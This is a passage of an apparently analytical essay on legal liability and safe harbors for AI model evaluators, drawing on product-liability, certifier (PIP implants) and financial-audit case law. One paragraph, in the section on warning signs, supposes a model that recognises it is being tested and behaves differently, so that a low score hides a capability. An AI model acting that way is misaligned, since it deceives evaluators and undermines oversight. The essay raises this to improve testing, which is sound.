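Samuel Bailey's fishing boat hit a submerged stump in May 1973 and threw him into the water. The motor kept running, the boat turned back towards the stump, and the propeller killed him. His family sued the dealer, Boatland, arguing that the boat should have had a kill switch, which stops the motor if the operator falls out. Racing boats had used homemade versions for 30 years. An inventor named George Horton had applied for a patent on a simple one in January 1973, two months before Boatland assembled and sold Bailey's boat. But Horton kept the idea to himself until he got the patent in 1974, and Boatland's witnesses knew of no kill switch on the market before then.

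The jury found that the boat was not defective. An intermediate court ruled that the jury should not have heard that kill switches were unavailable, and ordered a new trial. The family was suing under strict liability, which depends on the product's condition rather than the seller's care, and the court thought the evidence concerned only Boatland's care.

The Texas Supreme Court restored the verdict in *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey* (1980). The majority distinguished industry custom from the state of the art, which it defined as the scientific knowledge, economic feasibility and practicalities of implementation at the time of manufacture. A safer design may exist and still not be feasible, because it takes time to put into use or costs too much. The state of the art was evidence for the jury to weigh, not a defense in itself, and the majority said it would have faced a different question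 if Boatland had shown only that it followed industry custom.

Justice Campbell, dissenting, thought Boatland had shown exactly that. He took the state of the art to mean what the industry knew, and the industry knew how to stop a motor. The boat's manufacturer had testified that he could have made a kill switch himself but hadn't thought of it. Campbell's objection seems right about the manufacturer, who could easily have built a kill switch even though the dealer couldn't buy one. Whether the safer design was feasible therefore depended on whose abilities the court considered.

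### A danger that nobody knew about

Two years later, workers in New Jersey were suing companies that had sold asbestos products without a warning since the 1930s. The companies said that doctors had not recognised the danger to insulation workers until the 1960s, but a federal judge in Texas had concluded that the industry could have known by the mid-1930s. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court assumed that the companies were right about the history and still refused to let them use the defense.

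The court reasoned that the state of the art explains why a defendant was not at fault, but fault is irrelevant under strict liability. In its view, the asbestos was unsafe whether or not anyone knew it, and the companies that sold it should compensate the victims. The court also quoted the legal scholar Page Keeton, who had asked why a company should be liable for a risk that only a genius could discover but not for an equally large risk that nobody could discover.

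Under this rule, a company still has a reason to look for dangers, because it will pay for the harm caused by any it misses, but even the most thorough search does not protect it from liability.

The same court, the New Jersey Supreme Court, was less strict with a drug manufacturer in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's teeth had turned gray after her father, a doctor, gave her the antibiotic Declomycin when she was a small child. The court held that drug manufacturers must warn of dangers that they know about or should know about from "reasonably obtainable or available knowledge". That left it unclear whether asbestos companies could defend themselves by arguing that no one could have known of the danger. The federal District of New Jersey's *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986) decided that they still could not, even if every other kind of defendant could.

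*Feldman* also explains why strict liability doesn't cover doctors and dentists. They sell professional skill and judgment rather than goods, so they are liable only if they fail to take due care. A court would probably treat evaluators the same way. The claimant would then normally have to prove that the evaluator was careless, which would depend partly on what anyone could have known at the time. An evaluator therefore has some protection from liability for undiscoverable dangers even without a safe harbor. American law on product design has moved in the same direction. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* notes that the 1998 Restatement judges designs by weighing risks against usefulness, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability.

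### The European defense

European law states the defense explicitly. Under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, an injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the producer was at fault. Article 7(e) let the producer escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect.

Britain worded this differently in its own law, where the test was whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission sued, arguing that this wording would excuse any company that took its industry's usual precautions. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997) because the Commission had not shown that British courts would interpret the words that way.

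But the Court's own reading of Article 7(e) was demanding. Producers are held to the most advanced knowledge available, not to the practices of their industry. What a producer knew is irrelevant, because it is presumed to have been informed. The only limit is that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. The Court admitted that this condition would be difficult to interpret and left its interpretation to national courts.

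This is almost entirely the third meaning of state of the art. The asbestos companies would have had a defense under Article 7(e) if their account of the history was true. Boatland's evidence about what it could buy would not have helped, because the article concerns whether anyone could discover the danger, not fix it. Feasibility might still affect whether the boat was defective to begin with.

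The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, while older products remain under the old rules. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December, which is the date given in the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products* (2024).

The new directive expressly counts software as a product, so a company that develops an AI model and puts it on the market is a manufacturer. Article 11(1)(e) keeps the defense but extends the period it covers. The manufacturer must show that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Control includes the ability to supply updates. On the most natural reading, a developer that can still update its model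 can't rely on what people knew on the day of release. If a technique published six months later exposes a dangerous ability, the developer has to respond to it. The release of a better model does not by itself make the old one defective.

Other provisions help claimants who need evidence that developers usually hold. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and it presumes that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't comply. It must also presume a defect, or the causal link, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as injury and damage to property that isn't used exclusively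 for work. If a model broke into a company's systems, the company would have to rely on other laws.

Countries can also refuse the defense. A member state that already does so may keep its law if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. Member states may also introduce new exceptions for specific categories of product if these serve the public interest and are proportionate, but they generally have to wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. 9 December is also the deadline for putting the whole directive into national law. In early October 2026, a developer could not yet be sure which countries would allow the defense for software.

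The directive applies to manufacturers, importers, distributors and a few related businesses. An evaluator that only tests a model and writes a report isn't among them, so a claim against it would depend on national law, usually on proof of fault. In a claim against the developer, an evaluator's report that found no problem would be weak support for the defense, because the developer has to prove that nobody could have found the problem, and the report shows only that one evaluator didn't.

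### Does the defense keep people up to date?

In the first section's model, the shielded evaluator had no financial reason to adopt a better method. It would have a reason if the shield required ten weeks of work with the best published method instead of a fixed protocol. But this requirement assumes that everyone agrees which method is best and when it became available.

*Feldman* shows how much room there can be to dispute when a danger became discoverable. Declomycin belongs to a family of antibiotics called tetracyclines, and the experts on both sides agreed that some papers had linked tetracyclines to stained teeth by 1960. Feldman's expert thought the manufacturer should have started investigating in 1956, when a paper reported that the drug built up in the growing bones and teeth of mice. The company's expert replied that the early reports on patients concerned people with cystic fibrosis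 who had taken massive doses, and that two of the animal papers described fluorescence rather than staining. Declomycin had gone on sale only in 1959, and permanent teeth developing then would take two and a half years to emerge. That dispute involved seven publications and one side effect, but a dispute about elicitation could easily involve hundreds of papers, code releases and blog posts. Under the European rule, the defendant would have to prove that none of them was enough to make the danger discoverable.

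The defendant also has to guess beforehand what a court will treat as accessible. A paper at a major conference surely counts, but a technique posted on a small forum the night before the test may not. If this uncertainty is great enough, it will discourage care, as in Craswell and Calfee's analysis.

A method that one company keeps secret doesn't raise the standard for anyone else. Horton had an ordinary commercial reason to hide his kill switch until he had a patent. AI developers and evaluators have commercial reasons for secrecy too, and they may also worry that publishing a way to draw out dangerous abilities will help people misuse those abilities. The defense could encourage more secrecy, since an evaluator that publishes a better method raises the standard a court will apply to its next test.

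Perhaps the biggest problem is that the defense covers dangers no one could have discovered, but not those an evaluator missed because it stopped looking. The asbestos companies claimed that medicine had not yet identified the danger. An evaluator may use the best method in the world and still miss a capability because it stopped after ten weeks, when an eleventh week would have been enough to find it. On a literal reading of the European test, the defense would fail because someone could have discovered that capability with the knowledge of the time. Evaluators need a standard for how much searching is enough, and a rule about the state of knowledge doesn't provide one.

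### The legal risk of a better method

Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that courts' reliance on custom taxes people who invent better methods and subsidises those who copy conventional ones. Their example is a doctor, Jane, who finds a new way to stabilise the heads of patients with back injuries. It costs the same as the usual treatment but permanently injures 20 of every 1,000 patients instead of 50. Yet doctors who used the usual treatment may win every case, while those who used Jane's have to compensate all 20 victims.

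According to Parchomovsky and Stein, rules of evidence add to the problem. Many state courts exclude expert testimony that falls outside the scientific consensus, which makes a new method harder to defend. Parchomovsky and Stein expect innovators to settle for small improvements on conventional methods, or to develop an invention and then not sell it. They propose that courts either stop giving custom a special status and compare costs and benefits instead, or give worthwhile innovations the same status as custom.

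*The T.J. Hooper* is an obvious reply, since the court there faulted companies for not adopting an innovation. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) offers broader evidence from a survey of reported decisions about technology. It found that courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive, and rarely treat non-compliance as enough for liability on its own. If so, the example overstates both how safe Jane's colleagues are and how exposed Jane is.

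Hurwitz and Lu describe their set of cases as relatively small, and reported decisions leave out most settlements, where Parchomovsky and Stein think much of the pressure on innovators occurs. Parchomovsky and Stein's argument is strongest in medicine, where courts rely most on customary care. Even there, they expect people to go ahead with large improvements, so the harm would fall mainly on modest improvements that are expensive to develop.

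A safe harbor with a fixed protocol would bring Jane's problem into AI evaluation even if ordinary negligence law doesn't. Suppose an evaluator replaces one step of the protocol with a technique that usually finds more, and then misses something the old step would have caught. It would lose its protection because it departed from the protocol. It could run both the old step and the new technique, but it may not have the time or money. A remedy based on Parchomovsky and Stein's second proposal would protect an evaluator that departs from the protocol if it can show that it had good reason to expect the new technique to find at least as much.

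### Which yardstick for an evaluator?

For an evaluator, the three meanings are what most evaluators do, what a well-funded team could do, and the best method anyone has published. The table applies each meaning to an evaluator that missed a capability.

| Why the evaluator missed it | Most evaluators' practice | A well-funded team's abilities | Best published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| It didn't use a cheap, published method that few others used | Excused | Not excused | Not excused |
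| The published method cost more than even a well-funded team could justify | Excused | Excused | Not excused |
| Only the developer's staff knew the method | Excused | Arguable | Excused |
| It stopped a week too early | Excused if others stop as early | Depends on the cost of another week | Not excused |

Common practice is a poor standard for such a small field. If only a handful of organisations can test the most advanced models, judging them by common practice would let them set their own legal standard, which Hand said an industry could not do. If they all stopped after two or three days, as Irregular usually does, they would satisfy a rule based on custom, however little they could find in that time.

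A rule requiring evaluators to use the best published method would be too strict. No team can try everything in the literature, and some published techniques need computing budgets or access to the model's internal workings that outside evaluators don't have.

The remaining issue is feasibility, including the disagreement in *Boatland* about whose abilities count. If the court considers only what this evaluator could afford, the most poorly funded evaluators will have the lightest duties, and developers will have a reason to hire them. If it considers what the developer's staff could do, an evaluator will be liable for not using access it never had. Under a fairer test, the court would ask what a competent, well-funded team could have done with the access the developer actually gave. The evaluator could not then use its small budget as a defense, but the developer would bear the consequences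 of restricting access.

The published literature would still matter under this test. Evaluators could be required to know the accessible methods, though not to use them all. They could also be required to list in the report the important methods they left out and explain why. The developer would then learn before release that a promising technique remained untried, and could pay for another week of testing.

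Without a statute, courts will probably decide this case by case. Hurwitz and Lu point out that AI standards are appearing before engineering practices have stabilized and before there is much experience of accidents. They expect courts to use the standards mainly as evidence, such as a benchmark for what was feasible, and not as safe harbors.

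## The certifier of the faulty breast implants

TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection group, certified a product that hurt people but did not make or sell it, unlike the companies in the last two sections. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, hired TÜV Rheinland to check how it made silicone breast implants. For years, PIP secretly filled many of them with a cheap industrial gel. Thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland, which argued that it had done what the rules required. That defense succeeded against a German patient's claim, but French courts have ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay.

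### What the certifier had to check

Under a 1993 EU directive, PIP could not sell its implants without a certificate from a notified body, an inspection organisation designated by an EU country. PIP chose and paid its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, as developers usually do with evaluators. TÜV Rheinland had to audit PIP's quality system, its written procedures for designing, making and inspecting the implants, and return periodically to check that PIP still followed them. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, TÜV Rheinland also had to examine the design. Under the directive, a notified body "may" visit unannounced and run tests where necessary.

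According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, TÜV Rheinland first approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed its approval three times. In February 2004 PIP submitted an implant design that specified a silicone gel from an American supplier, Nusil, and TÜV Rheinland certified it 19 days later. But according to the judgment, criminal investigators established that PIP had been using a different gel since October 2002, so it was already departing from the design when TÜV Rheinland certified it.

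According to the papers in the German case, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined business records or had the implants inspected. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP : la Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès* reports 13 inspections from October 1997 to January 2010.

TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) blames a sophisticated fraud in which PIP gave the auditors extensive documents about the declared gel and hid the evidence of any other. TÜV Rheinland adds that its role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. According to figures its lawyers gave the French courts, the implants' rupture rate was around 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, which was average for silicone implants, and increased only in late 2009.

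French health inspectors found the other gel in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. It had sold nearly a million implants since 2001. About 30,000 French women were affected, and more than 18,000 of them had their implants removed. Gen Re, a reinsurer, estimates more than 400,000 potential claimants worldwide and suggests that claimants pursued the certifier partly because PIP had too little insurance.

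### The ruling in Schmitt

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court thought the contract between PIP and its certifier did not protect patients, and that including them would extend the certifier's liability indefinitely. It also found no fault, because regular announced visits were enough when nobody had reason to suspect anything. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, then asked the EU's top court what the directive required.

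The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) held that the directive imposed no general duty on notified bodies to make surprise inspections, examine devices or read business records. Several parties had argued that these measures were optional, and the judges agreed that notified bodies needed some discretion. But a notified body also had to make sure that the manufacturer kept to its approved system, and to suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate if the manufacturer did not. These duties would be "a dead letter" if the notified body could ignore evidence of a problem, so it was "under a duty to be alert". Once evidence suggested that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.

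The judges accepted that certification existed to protect patients, but neither that purpose nor the requirement that notified bodies carry liability insurance gave patients a right to compensation under the directive. National law would decide who could sue, as long as it treated these claims no worse than similar domestic ones and did not make them impossible in practice.

### Different results in Germany and France

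The Bundesgerichtshof's *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017) applied the European ruling that June and dismissed Schmitt's appeal. In another case, the Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020) held that patients could not claim under PIP's contract with its certifier. German law separately allows claims by people injured by the breach of a statute meant to protect them, so the contract ruling doesn't rule out every patient's claim.

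French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013. An appeal court cleared it two years later, and Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported that hundreds of women would have to repay their damages. The Cour de cassation annulled that decision in October 2018. AFP's *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (2018) reported that TÜV Rheinland still called the fraud "undetectable". In February 2021 another appeal court, in Aix-en-Provence, ordered the company to pay more than 13,000 women €3,000 each. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) quotes that court on the "obvious discrepancy" between the gel PIP bought and the implants it made.

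The countries differ partly because French courts could apply a general rule that people must compensate others for damage they cause through their own fault, without first asking whom a contract or statute was supposed to protect. The French courts also had facts that do not appear in the papers from Schmitt's case. Criminal investigators had found that PIP's purchases of Nusil gel dropped sharply from 2002. In 2004 it bought none, although it made about 20,000 of the implants that year. The certifier's auditors told the investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit. They had audited PIP's purchasing department repeatedly from November 2004.

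TÜV Rheinland replied, reasonably, that the international standards notified bodies use called for periodic audits and sampling unless the auditors knew of a warning sign. To compare the gel PIP bought with the implants it made, auditors would have had to pick out the Nusil orders from all of PIP's purchases, calculate how much gel the year's implants needed, and adjust for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV Rheinland argued that this made sense only if the auditors already suspected something.

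The Cour de cassation disagreed in May 2023. It called the mismatch an obvious anomaly in accounts the auditors admitted checking, and held that this anomaly justified a surprise visit. On this view, a warning sign can count even if the inspector didn't notice it, as long as it was in records the inspector reviewed.

According to a second judgment from the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the auditors did record large and recurring departures from PIP's approved procedures, including those for sterilisation and complaints. Yet they played down these departures and recommended that PIP keep its certification, while becoming steadily closer to the company.

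Both judgments partly overturned the appeal courts, mainly over dates. The Aix court had blamed the certifier for letting PIP mark its implants as compliant from April 2001, before the fraud began. A Paris court had held that the duty to make surprise visits began in September 2006, although the accounts already showed that PIP had bought no approved gel in 2004. The Aix court's findings suggested that the auditors should have noticed this during their visit of 24 to 26 November 2004. A compliance defense with an exception for warning signs would lead to similar disputes over dates, because it would protect the defendant up to a date that a court works out years later.

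The French rulings also matter for claims by people who never read an evaluator's report, which looked doubtful under American law. PIP's patients had no contract with TÜV Rheinland, but the Cour de cassation allowed claims by patients and distributors outside the EU because the mark of European approval had given them confidence in the implants. It also allowed women with no detectable symptoms to be compensated for anxiety.

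Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) cites another French decision, from January 2024, as authority that the certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections or ones prompted by the facts. In the latest award, on 29 January 2026, the commercial court in Toulon set final damages of between €6,000 and €47,000 each for 371 women, most of them British. The Spanish news agency EFE reports that their lawyer expects more such decisions over the following two years. Following the usual audit procedure therefore protected TÜV Rheinland against Schmitt but not against the French claims. The company was held liable in France even though the criminal courts had recognised it as a victim of PIP's fraud.

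### Surprise inspections

The EU responded to the scandal by changing what certifiers have to do. A 2013 recommendation from the European Commission set benchmarks for unannounced audits because certifiers had interpreted the old rules in different ways. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made these audits compulsory at least once every five years, in addition to yearly surveillance audits. For devices in the highest risk class, it also tells certifiers to check routinely, where appropriate, that the quantities of material a manufacturer bought match the quantities in its finished products. TÜV Rheinland had called this comparison too complex to make without grounds for suspicion.

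A manufacturer can prepare for any check it knows about, and a surprise visit addresses this weakness in a way that a longer checklist does not. AI evaluators could apply the same idea by keeping some test tasks secret from the developer, or by retesting the version that customers use.

The EU may now partly reverse the change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed allowing unannounced audits only "for-cause", according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). Surveillance audits would happen every two years, and certifiers could routinely conduct audits remotely (Mondaq, *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, 2026). MedTech Europe (2026), which represents manufacturers, argues that this would free qualified staff for the controls that catch real risks. TÜV-Verband, an association of certifiers, warns in its statement *Medizinprodukte*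 that many defects would come to light only after someone became suspicious or got hurt. The association has an interest too, since it complains that the plans endanger the notified bodies' economic basis. The reform is not yet law. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*.

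The proposal would bring the law on surprise visits back close to the rule in Schmitt. That rule takes little work to follow when manufacturers are honest, but it relies on a warning sign reaching someone who will recognise it.

### A protocol that protects until something looks wrong

A safe harbor for AI evaluators could use the same intermediate rule. An evaluator that completed the protocol would be protected unless its own records contained evidence that the result might be wrong and it failed to follow up. It could follow up by repeating the test, repairing the test setup or trying another elicitation technique. If it had no time to do any of these, it would have to describe the doubt in its report.

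This would give evaluators a good deal of certainty in ordinary cases without excusing them for ignoring an odd result. It would not make them adopt every new method. In the first section's example, the staff who knew of a newer technique would probably keep their protection, because the existence of a better technique is not evidence about this model. If they had tried the technique on a few tasks and the model's score had jumped, that would have been a warning sign.

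However, the rule can favor a certifier that examines less. TÜV Rheinland did better when the record showed that it had never opened the accounts than when the record showed that its auditors had. An evaluator that keeps few transcripts of its tests, or never reads them, will likewise have fewer warning signs to answer for. The protocol would therefore have to require a minimum level of scrutiny, such as saving every transcript, reading a random sample and running part of the test twice.

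### Warning signs in an AI test

The most useful sign at PIP was a mismatch between two numbers, and evaluators could look for similar mismatches. If a model is far better than its predecessor at programming but no better at hacking, a poor test set-up may be lowering its hacking score. A poor set-up may also be the cause if a model scores much lower with the evaluator than with the developer on the same tasks. Transcripts may show that runs ended because a tool crashed, or that the scoring software counted refusals as failures.

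Erratic scores could also be a warning sign, but some variation is due to chance. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of success on each of 100 independent attempts. Its score will typically vary by about four percentage points, and the difference between two such runs by about six, so a gap of 20 points would be a strong reason to investigate. With only ten attempts per run, the typical difference is about 18 points, so chance could easily produce the same gap. A protocol that treated erratic scores as a warning sign would have to state the number of attempts and how large a gap counts.

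An evaluator might also find remarks in a model's written reasoning that it is probably being tested. A low score is weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Such a remark would have been unsurprising in Anthropic's hacking exercises, though, because the instructions described them as simulated. If any such remark triggered a duty to investigate, and remarks like it turned up in nearly every evaluation, the safe harbor would protect almost nobody. A more workable trigger might be a clear difference in scores between runs with and without such remarks.

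Some missed capabilities will produce no sign at all, because a bad test set-up can give low but steady scores.

### Harm that people could trace

PIP's fraud left physical evidence. Inspectors could compare the gel in the factory with the gel in the approved design, and investigators could reconstruct years of purchases. Courts then worked backwards from a known fraud to the audit at which someone should have noticed it. If an evaluator misses an AI model's capability and nobody later elicits it, a court has no known failure to work backwards from. The PIP fraud continued for more than seven years even though a laboratory could identify the defect.

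TÜV Rheinland could also suspend the certificate PIP needed to sell its implants, a power that evaluators usually lack. An evaluator that sees a warning sign can test further and tell the developer, but it generally can't stop the release, so its duty would have to be narrower. Because injured people will rarely be able to enforce that duty, someone would have to review a sample of evaluators' transcripts without waiting for harm, much as inspectors review financial auditors' files.

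## Financial auditors and their published standards

Financial auditors have worked under published standards for decades, and researchers have tested whether legal protection would make them more willing to try new methods. Illinois has also written their standards into AI law. From 2028, the state will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and that auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", the phrase American accountants use for their own rules.

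### What an audit promises

A financial auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present its financial position fairly. The company follows accounting principles when it records its debts and sales, and the auditor follows auditing standards when checking the result. The auditor must be competent and independent, plan the work, and collect and record enough evidence to support an opinion. According to an old training outline by the US General Accounting Office, the auditor also states in the report whether the examination met the standards. The profession used to write these standards itself. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which now writes the standards for audits of public companies.

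An audit gives reasonable assurance but no guarantee. *Headed for trial?* (Gies College of Business, 2024) explains that auditors look for big problems and don't necessarily catch every error. An AI evaluator who reports finding no dangerous ability makes a similar claim, but nobody has defined "reasonable" assurance for AI evaluations.

### The auditors of Continental Vending

Harold Roth was president of Continental Vending Machine Corporation and also ran Valley Commercial Corporation, a small lender in the same building. Continental lent money to Valley, and Valley lent it to Roth, who used it to trade shares. By February 1963 Valley owed Continental $3.9 million and could not repay it, because Roth could not repay Valley. Continental's auditors, from the firm Lybrand, Ross Bros. & Montgomery, knew this when they certified the accounts for 1962.

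The auditors had accepted securities from Roth and his family as collateral for the debt. But about 80% of these were Continental's own shares and debentures, which would lose their value just when Continental needed the money. A footnote in the accounts described them only as "marketable securities" and left out Roth's borrowing. Five days after Continental mailed the accounts to shareholders, the collateral was worth $395,000.

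A jury convicted three of the auditors of crimes over the false statement. Eight leading accountants had testified for them that, apart from one error, the footnote was consistent with accepted principles and standards. The defendants asked the judge to tell the jury to convict only if they had wilfully departed from those standards. The judge refused, and the Second Circuit upheld the convictions in *United States v. Simon* (1969). Judge Friendly wrote in the court's opinion that such testimony "may be highly persuasive, but it is not conclusive".

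The ruling leaves considerable room for defenses based on published standards. Friendly noted that the experts had cited no specific rule, only the need for an honest judgment, so a defendant who had followed a specific rule might do better. The trial judge had told jurors to consider how far the standards dealt with circumstances like these, which resembles the Restatement's approach to product safety standards. Friendly thought that accepted principles were written for the usual case, in which the accountant has no reason to doubt the client's honesty. An auditor who did have reason for doubt had to "extend his procedures". The European court later imposed a similar duty on certifiers who saw warning signs.

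*Simon* is about auditors who hid what they knew. The closest parallel in AI testing would be an evaluator whose staff knew that a quarter of the test runs had crashed and who signed a report that didn't mention it. An evaluator who honestly fails to find a capability hasn't hidden anything. In *SEC v. Seaboard* (1982), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, said that an accountant has no duty beyond accepted standards to ensure a client's honesty (excerpted on Syfert, a legal research site). The two decisions are consistent if standards limit how hard an auditor must search for dishonesty but don't excuse silence about dishonesty the auditor has found.

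### Standards in front of a jury

Auditors who follow the standards still get sued. Peecher, Zhou and their colleagues interviewed 39 lawyers, trial consultants and expert witnesses, who averaged 31 years' experience in audit cases (Peecher and Zhou, 2025, *Why Auditors Need to Think Like Litigators for Risk Management*). Plaintiffs' lawyers argue simply that the company lost millions, so the auditor should have noticed. Defense lawyers have to teach the jury what an audit is and what the standards require, which takes a long time and may not work. The interviewees thought federal courts were friendlier to auditors than state courts.

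The interviews record what experienced litigators believe and don't measure how often careful auditors lose. Still, an evaluator would probably face a worse version of the same difficulty. By the time of a trial, someone will have elicited the dangerous ability, perhaps with a prompt short enough to show the jury, and the evaluator's lawyers will have to explain why a competent tester might not have thought of it.

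### When a stricter standard lowers quality

Gao and Zhang (2019), in *Auditing standards, professional judgment, and audit quality*, show how a stricter standard could produce worse audits. Standards force careless auditors to do more, but they also encourage what Gao and Zhang call a compliance mentality and give auditors less reason to become competent.

Their 2017 working paper of the same name describes a company that hires an auditor before it invests in a project that may be bad. More work lowers the chance that the auditor will approve a bad project, but the risk differs from client to client, and only an auditor with expertise can judge it. The auditor first invests in expertise, then learns whether it would have to pay for a mistake, and then decides how much work to do. The standard sets a minimum amount of work for every auditor.

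In a simplified version with invented numbers, one project in ten is bad and would lose the company $10m. The client's risk, *γ*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An auditor that does an amount of work *a*, also between 0 and 1, spends $625,000·*a*² and misses a bad project with probability *γ*(1 − *a*). An auditor that must pay for mistakes and can judge *γ* does best to set *a* at 0.8*γ*. If it can't judge *γ*, it treats every client as average and sets *a* at 0.4. An auditor that knows it will never pay does no work. The table gives the average chance of missing a bad project, first without a standard and then with one that requires *a* to be at least 0.4.

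| Auditor | No standard | Minimum of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Must pay, can judge the risk | 23% | 22% |
| Must pay, can't judge the risk | 30% | 30% |
| Will never pay | 50% | 30% |

The standard doesn't make any individual row worse, but it changes how many auditors are in each row. For an auditor that must pay for its mistakes, expertise in judging risk is worth about $33,000 per audit without the standard and about $17,000 with it, because the standard prevents the auditor from saving effort on safe clients. If expertise costs $25,000 per audit and there is a 90% chance that the auditor would have to pay for a mistake, expertise is worth having without the standard, and the average chance of a miss is 26%. Introducing the standard lowers this to between 22% and 23% at first, because auditors already have their expertise, but it rises to 30% after they stop investing in it.

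If the chance of having to pay is only 50%, expertise isn't worth its cost even without the standard. The standard then lowers the average chance of a miss from 40% to 30% without any loss of expertise.

Gao and Zhang find that the best standard is stricter when auditors are more likely to escape liability, when the work is simpler and when auditors face more competition. For AI evaluation, these factors conflict. Evaluators will usually escape liability for a missed capability, which favours a strict protocol. But the work is among the most complex kinds of testing, and few organisations can do it, which favours a loose one. Nobody has the data needed to work out from the model which side matters more.

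The model also understates the harm that a safe harbor could do, because its auditors remain liable after they comply. If compliance protected them, even those who could judge the risk would do only 0.4, and their expertise would be worth nothing. Gao and Zhang contrast their model with Ronald Dye's from 1993, in which compliance fully protects auditors from liability. In Dye's model, a standard that is too strict lowers quality because auditors decide that compliance costs too much and do less than they otherwise would have.

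The PCAOB's first major standard, in 2004, required very detailed testing of companies' internal controls, much of which auditors thought unnecessary. In 2007 the board removed many of these requirements, conceding that they could encourage "a checklist approach to compliance". Gao and Zhang warn that regulators who look only at early results will tend to set standards too high, because the loss of expertise shows up last.

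### How precise the standard should be

A standard can also leave auditors unsure what it requires. *Precision in auditing standards* (Willekens and Simunic, 2007) models a company whose directors decide how good an audit they want, after which the auditor decides how hard to work. Both can be liable to investors for a misstatement that their negligence left undetected. If the auditing standards become slightly vague, the auditor works harder, to be safe. If they become vaguer, the auditor works less and accepts the risk of not having complied, and beyond a further point it makes no effort.

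This resembles Craswell and Calfee's result about uncertain legal standards, but Willekens and Simunic also consider the client's directors. When the directors' legal duties are clear, they pay for accounts and audits good enough to meet them. As those duties become vaguer, the directors start to gamble too, and if the duties are vague enough, they have no demand for quality. A precise protocol for evaluators might therefore achieve little if the law on developers is vague, because the developer decides how much testing to buy.

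Neither paper tested its predictions on real audits. According to Gao and Zhang, a 2013 model by Ye and Simunic found that the ideal standard is fully precise if its writers can set it at the right level, but that some vagueness can help if they can't. People writing an elicitation protocol usually couldn't set it at the right level.

### Protecting the auditor's reasoning

In 2013 Mark Peecher, Ira Solomon and Ken Trotman proposed an audit judgment rule. It copies the business judgment rule, under which American courts don't second-guess most decisions that company directors make in good faith. Courts and inspectors would have to accept any judgment that an auditor made rigorously and in good faith, even if most auditors would have decided otherwise.

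Such a rule differs from a protocol shield mainly when the evaluator leaves the checklist. In each case below, the evaluator missed a capability.

| What the evaluator did | Protocol shield | Judgment rule |
|---|---|---|
| Completed every step and considered nothing else | Protected | Doubtful |
| Completed every step and recorded why a newer technique wasn't worth the time | Protected | Protected if the reasons were sound |
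| Replaced a step with a newer technique and recorded why | Not protected | Protected if the reasons were sound |
| Replaced a step and recorded no reasons | Not protected | Not protected |

The first row is doubtful because a court would have to decide whether following the checklist was itself a reasoned judgment. The third row makes the rule attractive because an evaluator could use a method published last week without waiting for anyone to revise the protocol. The rule therefore seems to solve the problem of Jane, the doctor in Parchomovsky and Stein's example who risks more by using a better treatment.

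An experiment suggests that an audit judgment rule may discourage auditors from using innovative procedures. Kang, Piercey and Trotman (2020), in *Does an Audit Judgment Rule Increase or Decrease Auditors' Use of Innovative Audit Procedures?*, asked audit managers and seniors to choose between traditional and innovative procedures. Those who had the judgment rule were less likely to choose the innovative ones, particularly when the audit was risky, even though they believed these were more effective. In a second experiment, with experienced auditors, confirmation from the firm's national office that the procedures were reasonable didn't help.

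Kang and colleagues suggest that the rule reminds auditors that they will have to defend the rigor of their work, which is easier to do with a familiar procedure. The finding is awkward for anyone who wants to protect AI evaluators in this way, since new methods matter most for the riskiest models.

I would not expect it to transfer completely.

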